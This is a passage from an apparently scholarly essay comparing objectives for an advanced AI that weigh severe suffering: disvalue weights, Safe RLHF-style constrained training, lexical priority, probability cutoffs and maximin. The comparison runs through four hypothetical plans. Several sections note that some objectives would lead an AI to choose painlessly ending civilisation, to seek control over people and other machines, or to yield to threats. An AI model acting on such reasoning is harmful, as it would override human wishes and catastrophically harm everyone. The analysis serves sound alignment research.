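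He also doubts one intuition behind the stronger view. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her for its own benefit. When he imagines her in a distant country, suffering for unrelated reasons, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too small to compensate for her suffering. If he is right, the story supports a rule about what an AI may do to others rather than a weight on outcomes.

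### Whether the worst experiences are more intense than the best

A person could give happiness and suffering equal moral weight and still expect the worst experiences to be further from neutral than the best. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Rachels, who thinks a person is better off having a neutral experience than spending equal time in the worst suffering and in ecstasy.

A designer who agrees should change the utilities in the table and leave k alone. If the disaster is really ten times as bad as the table assumes, its utility is −1,000,000. Plan A then scores −11 and Plan C about 9, as they do with a weight of ten. But Plan S stays at −1,000 instead of falling to −10,000, because only the disaster was underestimated. A designer who corrects the utility and also sets k to ten for the same reason counts the intensity twice, and the AI will treat the disaster as a hundred times worse than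 the original table did.

Whether the weight k or the utilities should reflect the greater intensity of suffering depends on how the designer defines the units. A writer who posts as Benthamite answers Ord's charge of incoherence with a physical definition. One unit of happiness is the happiest possible brain that can be built from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that can be built from the same particles. This gives a weight of two a definite meaning, but it also makes the best and worst states equal in size by stipulation. If the worst state is in fact more intense, a person using this scale has to put the whole difference into k, whereas someone whose utilities already include the difference should not count it again in k.

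Other empirical claims about suffering don't justify giving it extra weight either. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that more arrangements of matter probably amount to strong suffering than to anything people would highly value, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce suffering by accident. That is a reason to assign bad outcomes a higher probability, but not to count them more heavily. Ord considers it perfectly reasonable to believe that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness. If that belief is true, an AI that correctly estimated the effects of its actions would act on it without giving suffering extra weight.

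There is little evidence on intensity even for people, and Rachels's comparison is a judgement about human experience. Nobody knows the range of feeling a digital mind might have, so the relevant ratio for a near miss could be smaller than the human one or much larger.

### A margin for mistakes in the objective

An engineer who distrusts an estimate of the load on a bridge builds the bridge to carry several times that load. An AI's designer could choose a high k for the same reason. If the AI underestimates the chance of disaster by a factor of ten, a weight of ten cancels the error. If it also underestimates the size of the disaster by a factor of ten, cancelling both errors takes a weight of a hundred. If the original estimates were right, the extra weight makes the AI too cautious, and it may give up some good as a result.

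The margin works only for harm that the AI recognises. If the AI notices only a tenth of the disvalue in Plan A's and Plan C's disasters, it will switch to C once k passes about 98, so a large enough weight can still make up for the disvalue it misses. But if its idea of a good life is so distorted that it scores the miserable creatures at +1,000, Plan A has an upside of 990 and no disvalue, and the AI chooses it at every k.

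Mistakes in the opposite direction do more damage as k rises. With a weight of ten, an AI that counts grief, effort or boredom as serious disvalue will sacrifice up to ten units of real good to prevent one unit of something harmless. A high weight therefore gives a useful margin for numerical errors but does little to protect against a wrong concept of suffering.

### How machine learning sets the weight

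In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Developers who also want to limit harm can add a second score, called a cost, and set a budget that the expected cost must not exceed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method for this kind of constrained training. The system maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − budget)

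where λ, the penalty multiplier, is never negative. If the system exceeds the budget, the training procedure raises λ, and harmful behaviour becomes more expensive. If the system stays under the budget, λ falls.

The multiplier λ plays the same role as k, but the developer sets a limit on expected harm and the weight is adjusted during training. Suppose the AI in the example may not exceed an expected disvalue of 50. While λ is below 9.8, the AI always picks Plan A, with a disvalue of 100, so λ rises. Above 9.8, it always picks Plan C, with a disvalue of 0.1, so λ falls. Its best policy within the limit is to pick A about half the time, with λ at about 9.8. If A's upside were one billion, the same limit would push λ up to about 9.9 million. Setting a limit on expected harm therefore makes the weight adjust to large upsides that would outweigh the harm if the weight were chosen in advance.

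Some versions lose this advantage. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on a small language model, caps the multiplier λ at a fixed maximum, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed one that applies only while the average cost is over the limit.

The best-known use of the method on language models modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately on each, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence,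 privacy violations and self-harm. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so the safety labels provide the fixed zero that any disvalue weight needs.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of its answers to test prompts harmful before the training and 2.45 percent after, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round, the researchers also wrote new prompts designed to make the latest model misbehave, so the multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement.

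In a separate comparison that better isolates the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. Weights of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other, as did weights of 0.5 or less. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated them below the adjustable multiplier. This suggests the best fixed weight is hard to guess, even when developers can retrain a chatbot and compare the results.

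The cost model trained on data from all three rounds misjudged whether an answer was safe or harmful in about one in seven test cases. A higher multiplier gives these mistakes more influence over what the language model learns.

### Why a limit on average harm misses rare disasters

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was zero in the first round and −3 in the next two.

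An average lets many harmless answers offset one terrible answer. If 9,999 answers have a harm score of −4 and one has a score of 9,000, the average is about −3.1, which satisfies the limit of −3. Averaging is also a problem for the four plans, even though they have no negative scores to offset the disaster. Plan A's expected disvalue of 100 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000. A plan certain to cause 100 units of ordinary harm has the same expected disvalue, so a limit on the average must accept both plans or reject both. Raising the weight on disvalue doesn't separate them, because it multiplies both figures by the same amount.

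Training also has to estimate the average cost from a sample. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million times, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain no such answer about 99 percent of the time. The measured cost then stays low, so the multiplier does not rise. Even if a catastrophic answer appears in the sample, the cost model may understate how bad it is. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that every cost lies between fixed bounds. If the upper bound were 10 and an ordinary harmful answer scored 5, the worst imaginable answer would count as only twice as bad as the ordinary one.

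Later work has tried to control more than the average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2025 method called HC-RLHF requires high confidence that a model meets its safety constraint. This helps with sampling error, but the constraint still concerns expected cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. They rank each model's answers from lowest to highest cost, measure how much the new model improves at each rank, and require the total improvement to reach a set amount. They can also give more weight to the higher-cost ranks.

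They trained a three-billion-parameter model, using the same reward and cost models for their method and for Safe RLHF. When training counted only the costliest answers, 97 percent of the new model's answers were safe, against 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the starting model. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its average over the costliest answers was lower. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons. When training counted every position equally, 92 percent of answers were safe, no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement seems to come from the emphasis on the worst cases.

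The cost model used in training also classified answers as safe or unsafe, so the 97 percent partly reflects how well the language model had learned to produce answers that the cost model scores as safe. A different model judged answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. It rated the new model's answers better 28.6 percent of the time, Safe RLHF's better 24.9 percent of the time, and the rest as ties. Both figures varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so the new model's lead could be due to chance.

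The method's guarantee also has a gap, because the required total counts improvements and ignores positions where the new model is worse. A model could in principle qualify by improving its ordinary answers while its worst ones deteriorated. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero by the end of training. But they can check only the worst answers in a sample, as scored by a model that learned from ordinary harmful text, and an outcome as rare and extreme as Plan A's disaster would probably not be among them.

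## Lexical priority for preventing severe suffering

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. An AI with lexical priority for preventing extreme disvalue compares plans in the same way. It gives each plan a pair of numbers:

(−E, V)

E is a plan's expected extreme disvalue, and V is the expected value of everything else. Under lexical priority, the AI prefers the plan with the lower E, whatever the difference in V. If two plans have exactly the same E, it prefers the one with the higher V. This removes the main weakness of a finite disvalue weight, which is that a large enough upside can make up for an increase in E.

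| Plan | Chance of extreme disvalue | Pair (−E, V) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (end civilisation) | 0 | (0, −1,000) | 1 |
| C (cautious) | 0.000001 | (−0.1, 10) | 2 |
| N (do nothing) | 0.00001 | (−1, 0) | 3 |
| A (ambitious) | 0.001 | (−100, 989) | 4 |

The AI chooses S, the only plan with no chance of extreme disvalue, although anyone who hopes for a flourishing civilisation will consider it the worst of the four plans. If the designer removes S, the AI chooses C.

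Adding the same amount to every plan's E or V leaves this ranking unchanged, so unlike a ranking that weights disvalue, it doesn't depend on where zero is set on the scale. But the ranking can change with where the designer draws the line between extreme disvalue and everything else.

### Which suffering comes first

The simplest version gives priority to preventing all suffering. An AI with this goal would give up any amount of happiness to spare one person a stubbed toe. It would behave much like an AI whose disvalue weight had grown without limit, except that it would not count the loss from painless extinction against Plan S, because painless extinction involves no suffering.

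A threshold view gives priority only to preventing suffering above a certain severity, so the AI can trade milder pains against pleasures in the ordinary way. The threshold applies to experiences, not totals. If the −50,000 line in the worked example applied to any total, 50,001 people with a harm of one unit each would count as extreme disvalue, but on the threshold view, mild harms don't add up in this way. So the example works only if every outcome below the line contains severe suffering.

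Many people already accept a similar priority when it comes to killing. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith discusses the principle that nobody should take an innocent life to spare any number of people mild headaches. He quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who called it "obviously true". Defenders of the threshold view likewise think that no amount of mild discomfort can outweigh torment.

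The case for lexical priority is stronger if a future civilisation is very large. Suppose an AI simply adds up value, and one life of torment counts as −10 million. A benefit of 0.001, too small for anyone to notice, adds up to 10²² across 10²⁵ minds. The AI would accept nearly a million billion lives of torment in exchange. With a higher finite weight on torment, it would accept fewer such lives, but it would still make the trade if enough minds benefited. Someone who thinks no number of unnoticeable benefits could justify this has a reason to want lexical priority.

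Critics sometimes ask how hot an object must be before the suffering it causes takes lexical priority. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that the threshold concerns how bad an experience feels, not the stimulus that causes it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* adds that a person can follow lexical priority in practice without accepting it in theory. A designer who doubts the theory might still adopt the priority in practice to keep an AI from making the trade above.

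Lexical views also offer a possible response to some impossibility theorems in population ethics, which prove that several attractive principles cannot all be true. Moreno applies one of these theorems to the question of which life would be best for a single person, and includes a "Negative Lexicality View" among five possible responses.

### Giving up continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single number. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing each of two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. The last condition is continuity, which means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r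 is exactly as good as q.

Suppose the flourishing future is worth +1,000, the modest improvement +10 and the disaster −100,000. Under expected value, a gamble with about a 0.98 percent chance of disaster, and the flourishing future otherwise, is as good as the modest improvement. A lexical AI has no such balancing point, because it ranks the gamble below the modest improvement if there is any chance of disaster and above it if there is none. This violates continuity, which requires a balancing point. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that continuity fails in this way whenever adding any chance of some outcome makes a safe gamble worse than every other safe gamble.

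People who defend continuity point out that it fits ordinary behaviour. Many say they would never accept a gamble between death and winning $10, at any odds, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Smith, who quotes this example from Steele and Stefánsson, thinks the two choices differ. A fatal accident on a quiet street would need a special explanation, such as a driver losing consciousness, but drawing the losing ticket in a lottery would not. Someone can therefore ignore the first risk and refuse the second. But this reply applies to people who ignore some small risks, and an AI that ranks plans by the pairs above ignores none.

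An AI that gives up continuity can still choose coherently. Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent meeting the other three conditions still maximises expected utility, but its utilities may be lists of numbers, which it compares in dictionary order.

No real-valued function can represent the whole ranking. Suppose one did, and consider two plans for each probability of disaster between 0 and 1, one with a small ordinary benefit and one with a large benefit. The function must give the second plan a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two plans' numbers. Gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, because both plans with the lower probability rank above both plans with the higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as probabilities, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

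For a fixed list of plans, a large enough finite weight on extreme disvalue gives the same order as lexical priority. For the four plans here, any weight above about 10,100 does this. If C's risk were a thousand times smaller, the designer would need a weight of about 10.1 million. No finite weight works for every possible list.

An infinite weight doesn't work either. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. If Plan S were unavailable, an AI using an infinite weight would be indifferent between A, C and N. Ordered pairs avoid this problem because the probabilities still affect the first number.

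### The sequence argument

Suppose pain has a hundred levels, from a mild itch at level 1 to torment at level 100, and neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. It seems plausible that a million people suffering at one level is worse than one person suffering at the level above. If so, a million pains at level 99 are worse than one torment, and a million million at level 98 are worse still. Repeating this step down to level 1 implies that 10⁵⁹⁴ mild itches are worse than one torment. This leaves no room for a lexical threshold, although each step looked reasonable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have studied such sequences formally.

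A defender can reject one of the steps by claiming that, at some level of pain, no number of pains at that level is worse than one slightly more intense pain. This seems to require a huge jump in badness between two almost identical experiences. *Lexicality a variety of possible views*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, disputes this by comparing a neutral experience with a very slightly bad one. They differ only slightly, yet no number of neutral experiences adds up to anything bad. The comparison shows that a lexical difference need not be large. It gives less support to a threshold among pains, because mild pains add to a total and neutral experiences don't.

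Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a formal result to show that some lexical views need no such jump. The sequence argument assumes that a trade that is right once is right a million times over, since it replaces each of the million pains at level 99 with a million at level 98. A defender can accept every step for a single pain and still deny this assumption. An invented scale with three levels shows how:

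| Number of pains | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Two | 3 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| More and more | no limit | approaches 2 | approaches 1 |

On this scale, enough moderate pains are worse than one severe pain, and two mild pains are worse than one moderate pain. But one severe pain, at 1.5, is worse than any number of mild pains, because their total never reaches 1. The argument fails because it takes several moderate pains to outweigh one severe pain, and no number of mild pains can outweigh that many moderate pains.

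The drawback is that each additional mild pain counts for less when many other people are already in pain. Smith objects to such schemes because they value one person's wellbeing differently from another's. The scale is an ordinary real-valued function, so it gives severe pain no special priority under risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe pain counts for 0.0015, far less than one certain mild pain. For a designer, the scale is closer to bounded utility than to ordered pairs.

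Another reply is that the boundary is vague, and perhaps some groups of milder pains are neither worse than a severe pain, nor better, nor equally bad. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley discusses the parallel problem for good lives. He argues that lexical views must either accept that some life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or leave a great many populations impossible to rank. He also argues that views without lexical priority, which he calls Archimedean, face a similar dilemma, so giving up the threshold does not remove the difficulty.

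The sequence argument is a serious problem for an exact theory of value, but a less serious one for a backup objective. The outcomes that designers fear from a near miss lie at the far end of the sequence, where nobody disputes that the suffering is severe. Designers could draw the line for severe suffering anywhere in a wide range and still cover those outcomes. Its exact position matters more for an AI that makes everyday decisions about pains near the line.

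### When any difference in risk decides

The risk objection applies wherever the designer puts the line. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, develops an argument that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had made against absolute moral rules. Nearly every action has some chance of leading to nearly any result. A defender of lexical priority has to say which of these chances matter, and Huemer considers three answers:

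- Any chance above zero takes priority over all lesser goods.
- Only certainty does, so a large enough lesser good can justify any smaller risk.
- Chances above some cutoff take priority, while a large enough lesser good can justify a chance below it.

Ordered pairs give the first answer. Suppose the AI compares Plan C with a plan that produces no benefit but that it estimates to be safer by one part in a trillion. The AI must choose the second plan. No estimate of the chance of a near miss is nearly that accurate, so errors in the AI's estimates would effectively determine its choice. Exact ties would be so rare that the AI would almost never consider V.

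Huemer illustrates the practical result with a donor who gives lexical priority to producing artistic masterpieces. Training almost any person as an artist has some chance of producing one, so the donor must give everything to art and nothing to helping the poor. An AI with lexical priority for preventing severe suffering would similarly put all its resources into ever smaller reductions in risk. It would accept any sure harm to avoid a tiny chance of a great enough one, an extreme form of negative recklessness that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls "negative fanaticism". It would also sacrifice any amount of ordinary goods to satisfy someone who credibly threatened to cause severe suffering.

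Huemer's second answer avoids these results, but the priority then almost never applies, because hardly any plan is certain to cause extreme disvalue. Plan A is not certain to cause it, so a large enough upside would justify the plan.

Some writers accept that small chances should decide important questions. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a lexical version of the precautionary principle for severe environmental harm. Beckers argues in *AAAI* that the possibility of an AI suffering far beyond human limits, however unlikely, obliges humanity to ban conscious AI. He does not defend a lexical theory, but he faces the same problem of tiny chances. He limits his argument to harms that people can be certain of preventing, as they can here by never trying to build such an AI, and he excludes any strategy certain to cause human extinction.

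The exclusion would remove Plan S but not a similar plan that ends civilisation painlessly with probability 0.999999 and otherwise leaves the world as it would be under Plan N. This plan's chance of extreme disvalue is one in a hundred billion, compared with one in a million for Plan C, so a lexical AI restricted by Beckers's rule would choose it.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

With a cutoff, the AI treats any chance of disaster below a certain probability as zero. In the worked example, any cutoff between one in a million and one in a thousand leads it to choose C, because it ignores C's risk but not A's, and C has a much higher V than S. Many people would find this more sensible than choosing either S or A.

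The difficulty appears when the AI acts more than once, because the answer depends on whether its acts are considered separately or together. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and each of two acts has a 0.6 in a million chance of disaster. The AI may do either one, but together they have a chance of about 1.2 in a million, which is above the cutoff. In Huemer's example, again about artists, a donor can give $10,000 to each of two artists, and each gift's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the cutoff. Each gift considered separately is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor, but if the two are considered as one gift of $20,000, they take priority over any benefit to the poor.

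An AI may make millions of decisions. If each of a million independent acts has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of disaster, every act passes the cutoff, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 59 percent.

The AI could apply the cutoff to all its acts together. Huemer argues against this approach using the example of criminal trials. A court might convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the cutoff, but over millions of trials it will still almost certainly punish someone innocent. It is also unclear whose acts to add up. If jurors count only their own past verdicts, an experienced juror needs stronger evidence than a new one. If they count everyone's, the required evidence increases with every trial in the country. An AI running as many copies would have the same problem. If each copy had its own risk allowance, making more copies would increase the total risk. If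 they shared one, a copy might have to stop working because of risks that others had taken.

Huemer also considers a cutoff on the risk to each individual. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a cutoff of 10 percent per person, the soldier must destroy a city, because no inhabitant faces more than a 10 percent risk. An AI that chose its victims at random from a vast population could satisfy such a limit while causing enormous suffering.

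Even for a single act, the verdict under a probability cutoff can depend on how outcomes are divided. In an example from Smith, someone wants to cure a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. Suppose the person ignores any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If "taking a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, so the person must not hand over a pill. If taking each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the person may ignore them all. But the harmless pills must then be treated separately too, so every outcome falls below the cutoff and none remain for calculating an expected value.

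Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) defends lexical priorities against the risk objection. To determine which outcomes to ignore, Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely one. As Smith explains, this always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but the verdict still changes with how finely someone divides the other outcomes.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, meaning they would need a special explanation, rather than outcomes that are merely improbable. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile needs no special explanation, however large the pile is, so a person must not ignore that risk. A fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy does need one, so a person may ignore it. Once outcomes are divided finely enough, dividing them further doesn't change the verdict. Smith acknowledges that his rule could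 permit someone to ignore a highly probable outcome, which he finds troubling.

Smith's rule looks badly suited to near misses. If an AI that had passed every test filled a galaxy with miserable creatures, people would certainly look for a special explanation, such as a hidden flaw in its goal. The rule might therefore entitle the designer to ignore this outcome even if its probability were one in a thousand, although safety work is largely about failures that need a special explanation.

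Any probability cutoff can also make the AI less cautious than it would be if it simply maximized expected value. If a plan has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster worth −10¹², that risk has an expected disvalue of 100,000. An AI that maximizes expected value would reject the plan unless it offered a comparable benefit, while an AI with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore the disaster.

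Huemer proposes abandoning lexical priority. If certainty of some harm gives a reason of finite weight W against an act, a probability p of that harm gives a reason of weight pW. This brings back the disvalue weight and the possibility that large upsides will outweigh it. Cutoffs that ignore small risks aren't clearly better, since they can fail when those risks add up.

### Training a system to put one goal first

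Engineers have built learning systems with lexically ordered goals. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a family of algorithms for this. The simplest keeps a separate table of estimates for each goal, recording how much reward the system can expect after each action in each situation. Suppose the higher goal is to avoid disaster and the lower one is to do useful work. At each step, the system

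1. finds the safest available action according to its estimates;
2. discards every action that is less safe by more than a small tolerance, τ;
3. finds the most useful of the remaining actions, and discards those that are less useful by more than τ;
4. picks at random from the actions that remain;
5. observes the result and updates both tables.

When the system updates its estimates of usefulness, it considers only future actions that would pass the safety comparison. It also occasionally tries a completely random action, less often over time, so that it keeps learning about actions that look bad.

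The tolerance, or slack (τ), gives the lower goal some influence. Learned safety estimates are hardly ever exactly equal, so with no slack the system would nearly always choose on safety alone. If the safety score is the chance of avoiding disaster, then of the four plans the system picks S when τ is below one in a million, C when τ is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and A when τ is larger.

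These are the same limits as for a cutoff, but slack measures how far a plan falls short of the safest one available. Removing a plan that the system would never have chosen can therefore change its choice. With τ at 0.0009995 for the safety comparison, Plan A falls just outside the tolerance because S is perfectly safe, and the system picks C. Without S, C is the safest plan, so Plan A falls just within the tolerance and the system picks A.

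Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually learns the best policy in lexical order, under certain conditions. The numbers of situations and actions must be finite, and the rewards bounded. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the higher goal can be as much as

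τ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below one that determines how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the loss can be a hundred times the tolerance. A tolerance of one in 100,000 at each step could then allow a total risk of about one in a thousand, which is Plan A's risk. Small allowances add up here just as they do with a cutoff.

The proof also requires the system to try every action in every situation infinitely many times. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy at the end of learning, but not safety during it. A system can't learn to avoid an irreversible catastrophe by causing it repeatedly, so it would have to train in a simulation, which would contain only the disasters its developers had thought to include.

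Another algorithm in the family works with neural networks. It improves the system on the higher goal, then on the lower one while keeping performance on the higher goal within τ of the level already reached. It does this with adjustable multipliers like the λ in constrained training, but the developer doesn't have to choose a harm budget beforehand, because training finds how safe the system can be and then keeps it close to that level. This helps when nobody knows what level of safety is achievable.

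Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies for lexical goals keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning that constrained training loses. Their example is a small map where some moves carry a 10 percent chance of an unsafe outcome. The best policy gives up a high reward from one square to take a safer route, but from another square, where both routes are equally safe, it takes the one with more reward. Reward, the lower-priority goal, matters on this map because its designers made some of the risks exactly equal, which would hardly ever happen outside a toy problem.

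Later work has focused on making the methods practical. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier approaches as heuristics that lack theoretical guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal. This is harsher than the proofs by Skalse and colleagues would suggest, although those proofs depend on demanding conditions. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they say could address both the theoretical and practical problems. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where a system learns from recorded data instead of experimenting. This avoids causing disasters during training, but records of ordinary operation are unlikely to include near misses.

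### A goal for the world or a limit on acts

A rule can be absolute without being a lexical goal. Kant thought people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Such rules limit what a person may do, but they don't require the person to minimise the number of broken promises or unjust punishments in the world.

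Suppose an AI could learn how to prevent a million cases of torment by running an experiment that torments a thousand simulated minds. A lexical goal of minimising torment would require it to run the experiment, while an absolute ban on tormenting anyone would forbid it. The lexical goal also gives the AI a reason to gain control over people and other machines, since any of them might cause severe suffering one day. An AI under a ban can comply by doing nothing, so it can always choose Plan N. A ban on killing would also rule out Plan S.

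A ban, however, does nothing to prevent disasters that other people cause. Plan N has ten times Plan C's risk of extreme disvalue, but a ban alone gives an AI no reason to take that difference into account. A designer could add an ordinary goal that favours Plan C, but that goal would then determine how much effort the AI put into preventing harm by others.

Limits on acts also face the problem of risk. Huemer considers the view that harming innocent people is always wrong when intended, but not always when it is a foreseen side effect. This seems to help because agents usually know their own intentions, but they may not know whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. A defender of the rule therefore still has to say what probability of innocence is too high. Similarly, an AI forbidden to torment sentient beings would have to estimate how likely a particular program is to be sentient.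 If the ban applied whenever there was any chance of sentience, the AI could run hardly any complex software, and if it required certainty, it would never apply. A cutoff between the two would let small risks accumulate over many programs.

A ban on intentionally or even knowingly causing severe suffering would also fail to prevent the typical near miss, because the AI that creates miserable creatures believes their lives are good. A ban on creating large numbers of new minds without human approval might prevent it, since the AI could obey that ban without judging whether the minds would be happy.

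## Maximin and other worst-case criteria

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald set it out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. John Rawls brought it into political philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people agreeing on their society's institutions without knowing their own talents or position, and argued that they would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. The rule appeals to a designer who fears a near miss because it ignores upsides, so a larger upside can never make up for a possible disaster.

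The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin bases decisions on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. He imagined someone living in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but he thought it did so only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

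Of the four plans, maximin picks S, which ends civilisation painlessly. S brings a certain loss of 1,000, while A, C and N could each end at −100,000. Without S, the other three tie, even though A's risk of disaster is a thousand times C's. Lexical priority also picks S, but it then ranks C above N and A because it accounts for the probability of disaster. Maximin would even rank C below the riskier A if C's disaster were worth −100,001 instead of −100,000.

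When the worst-off people in two societies fare equally well, Rawls breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off, and so on, as Harsanyi describes in a footnote. Applied to outcomes, this method picks C, whose second-worst outcome is +10, against 0 for A and N. But it picks C only because A happens to have a 1 percent chance of achieving nothing. If that 1 percent were added to the chance of the flourishing future, A's second-worst outcome would be +1,000, and the AI would pick A even though its chance of disaster would still be one in a thousand.

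### Which outcomes count as possible

S wins only because the table assumes it is certain to succeed. An attempt to end civilisation painlessly might fail and leave survivors in the hands of a hostile AI. If the designer includes that possibility, S also has a worst outcome of −100,000, and maximin ranks all the plans equally. Almost any act could conceivably lead to almost any disaster, so maximin gives no guidance to a designer who includes every conceivable outcome.

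So the designer has to leave some possibilities out, and which ones are left out largely determines what the AI picks. If the AI ignores outcomes less likely than one in 10,000, it picks C, as it does under lexical priority with the same cutoff. If it ignores everything less likely than 2 percent, A's worst remaining outcome is +1,000, so the AI picks A. The ignored risks can also add up, as they do under lexical priority.

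Wald and Rawls had in mind situations where people have no probabilities, so a cutoff would not be available. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on decisions under ignorance, compares maximin with an older rule, associated with Laplace, that treats all possibilities as equally likely. Under that rule, A scores −33,000, C −49,995, N −50,000 and S −1,000. The AI picks S again. Without S it picks A, but only because the table lists two tolerable outcomes for A and one for C. A designer who has even rough estimates of the risks would do better to use them.

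### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Rank-dependent theories keep the probabilities but give extra weight to outcomes near the bottom of the list. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one called risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from a plan's worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For Plan A this gives

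score = −100,000 + r(0.999) × 100,000 + r(0.989) × 1,000

If r(p) is p, Plan A scores 889, its expected value. A cautious agent uses a function that lies below p, such as p², which gives Plan A about 778 and Plan C 9.8. C overtakes A when the exponent reaches about 9, and the AI switches to S at roughly 10,150. As the exponent grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

A ninth power has about the same effect here as a disvalue weight of nine or ten, because it makes a small chance of disaster count for about nine times as much. It doesn't need a baseline, but as with a disvalue weight, a large enough upside can still outweigh the risk of disaster. If the flourishing future were worth one billion, A would win easily at the ninth power. Rank-dependent agents can also make inconsistent choices over time, which other agents could exploit.

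Buchak has also applied the idea to ethics, in a version of utilitarianism that gives more weight to people who are worse off. Her argument for it assumes that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, finds this assumption untenable. His objection matters less for AI design than for a theory of justice, because a designer who wants an AI to be careful about its own uncertain plans doesn't need a social contract to justify that.

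### Averaging the worst cases

A tail average, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, is the average outcome over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the worst end. If the fraction is 0.1 percent, Plan A's tail consists entirely of the disaster, so A scores −100,000. C's disaster fills a thousandth of its tail and the modest improvement fills the rest, for an average of about −90. N's disaster fills a hundredth of its tail and brings its average to −1,000, the same as S. The AI picks C because it has the highest tail average.

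| Criterion | A | C | N | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
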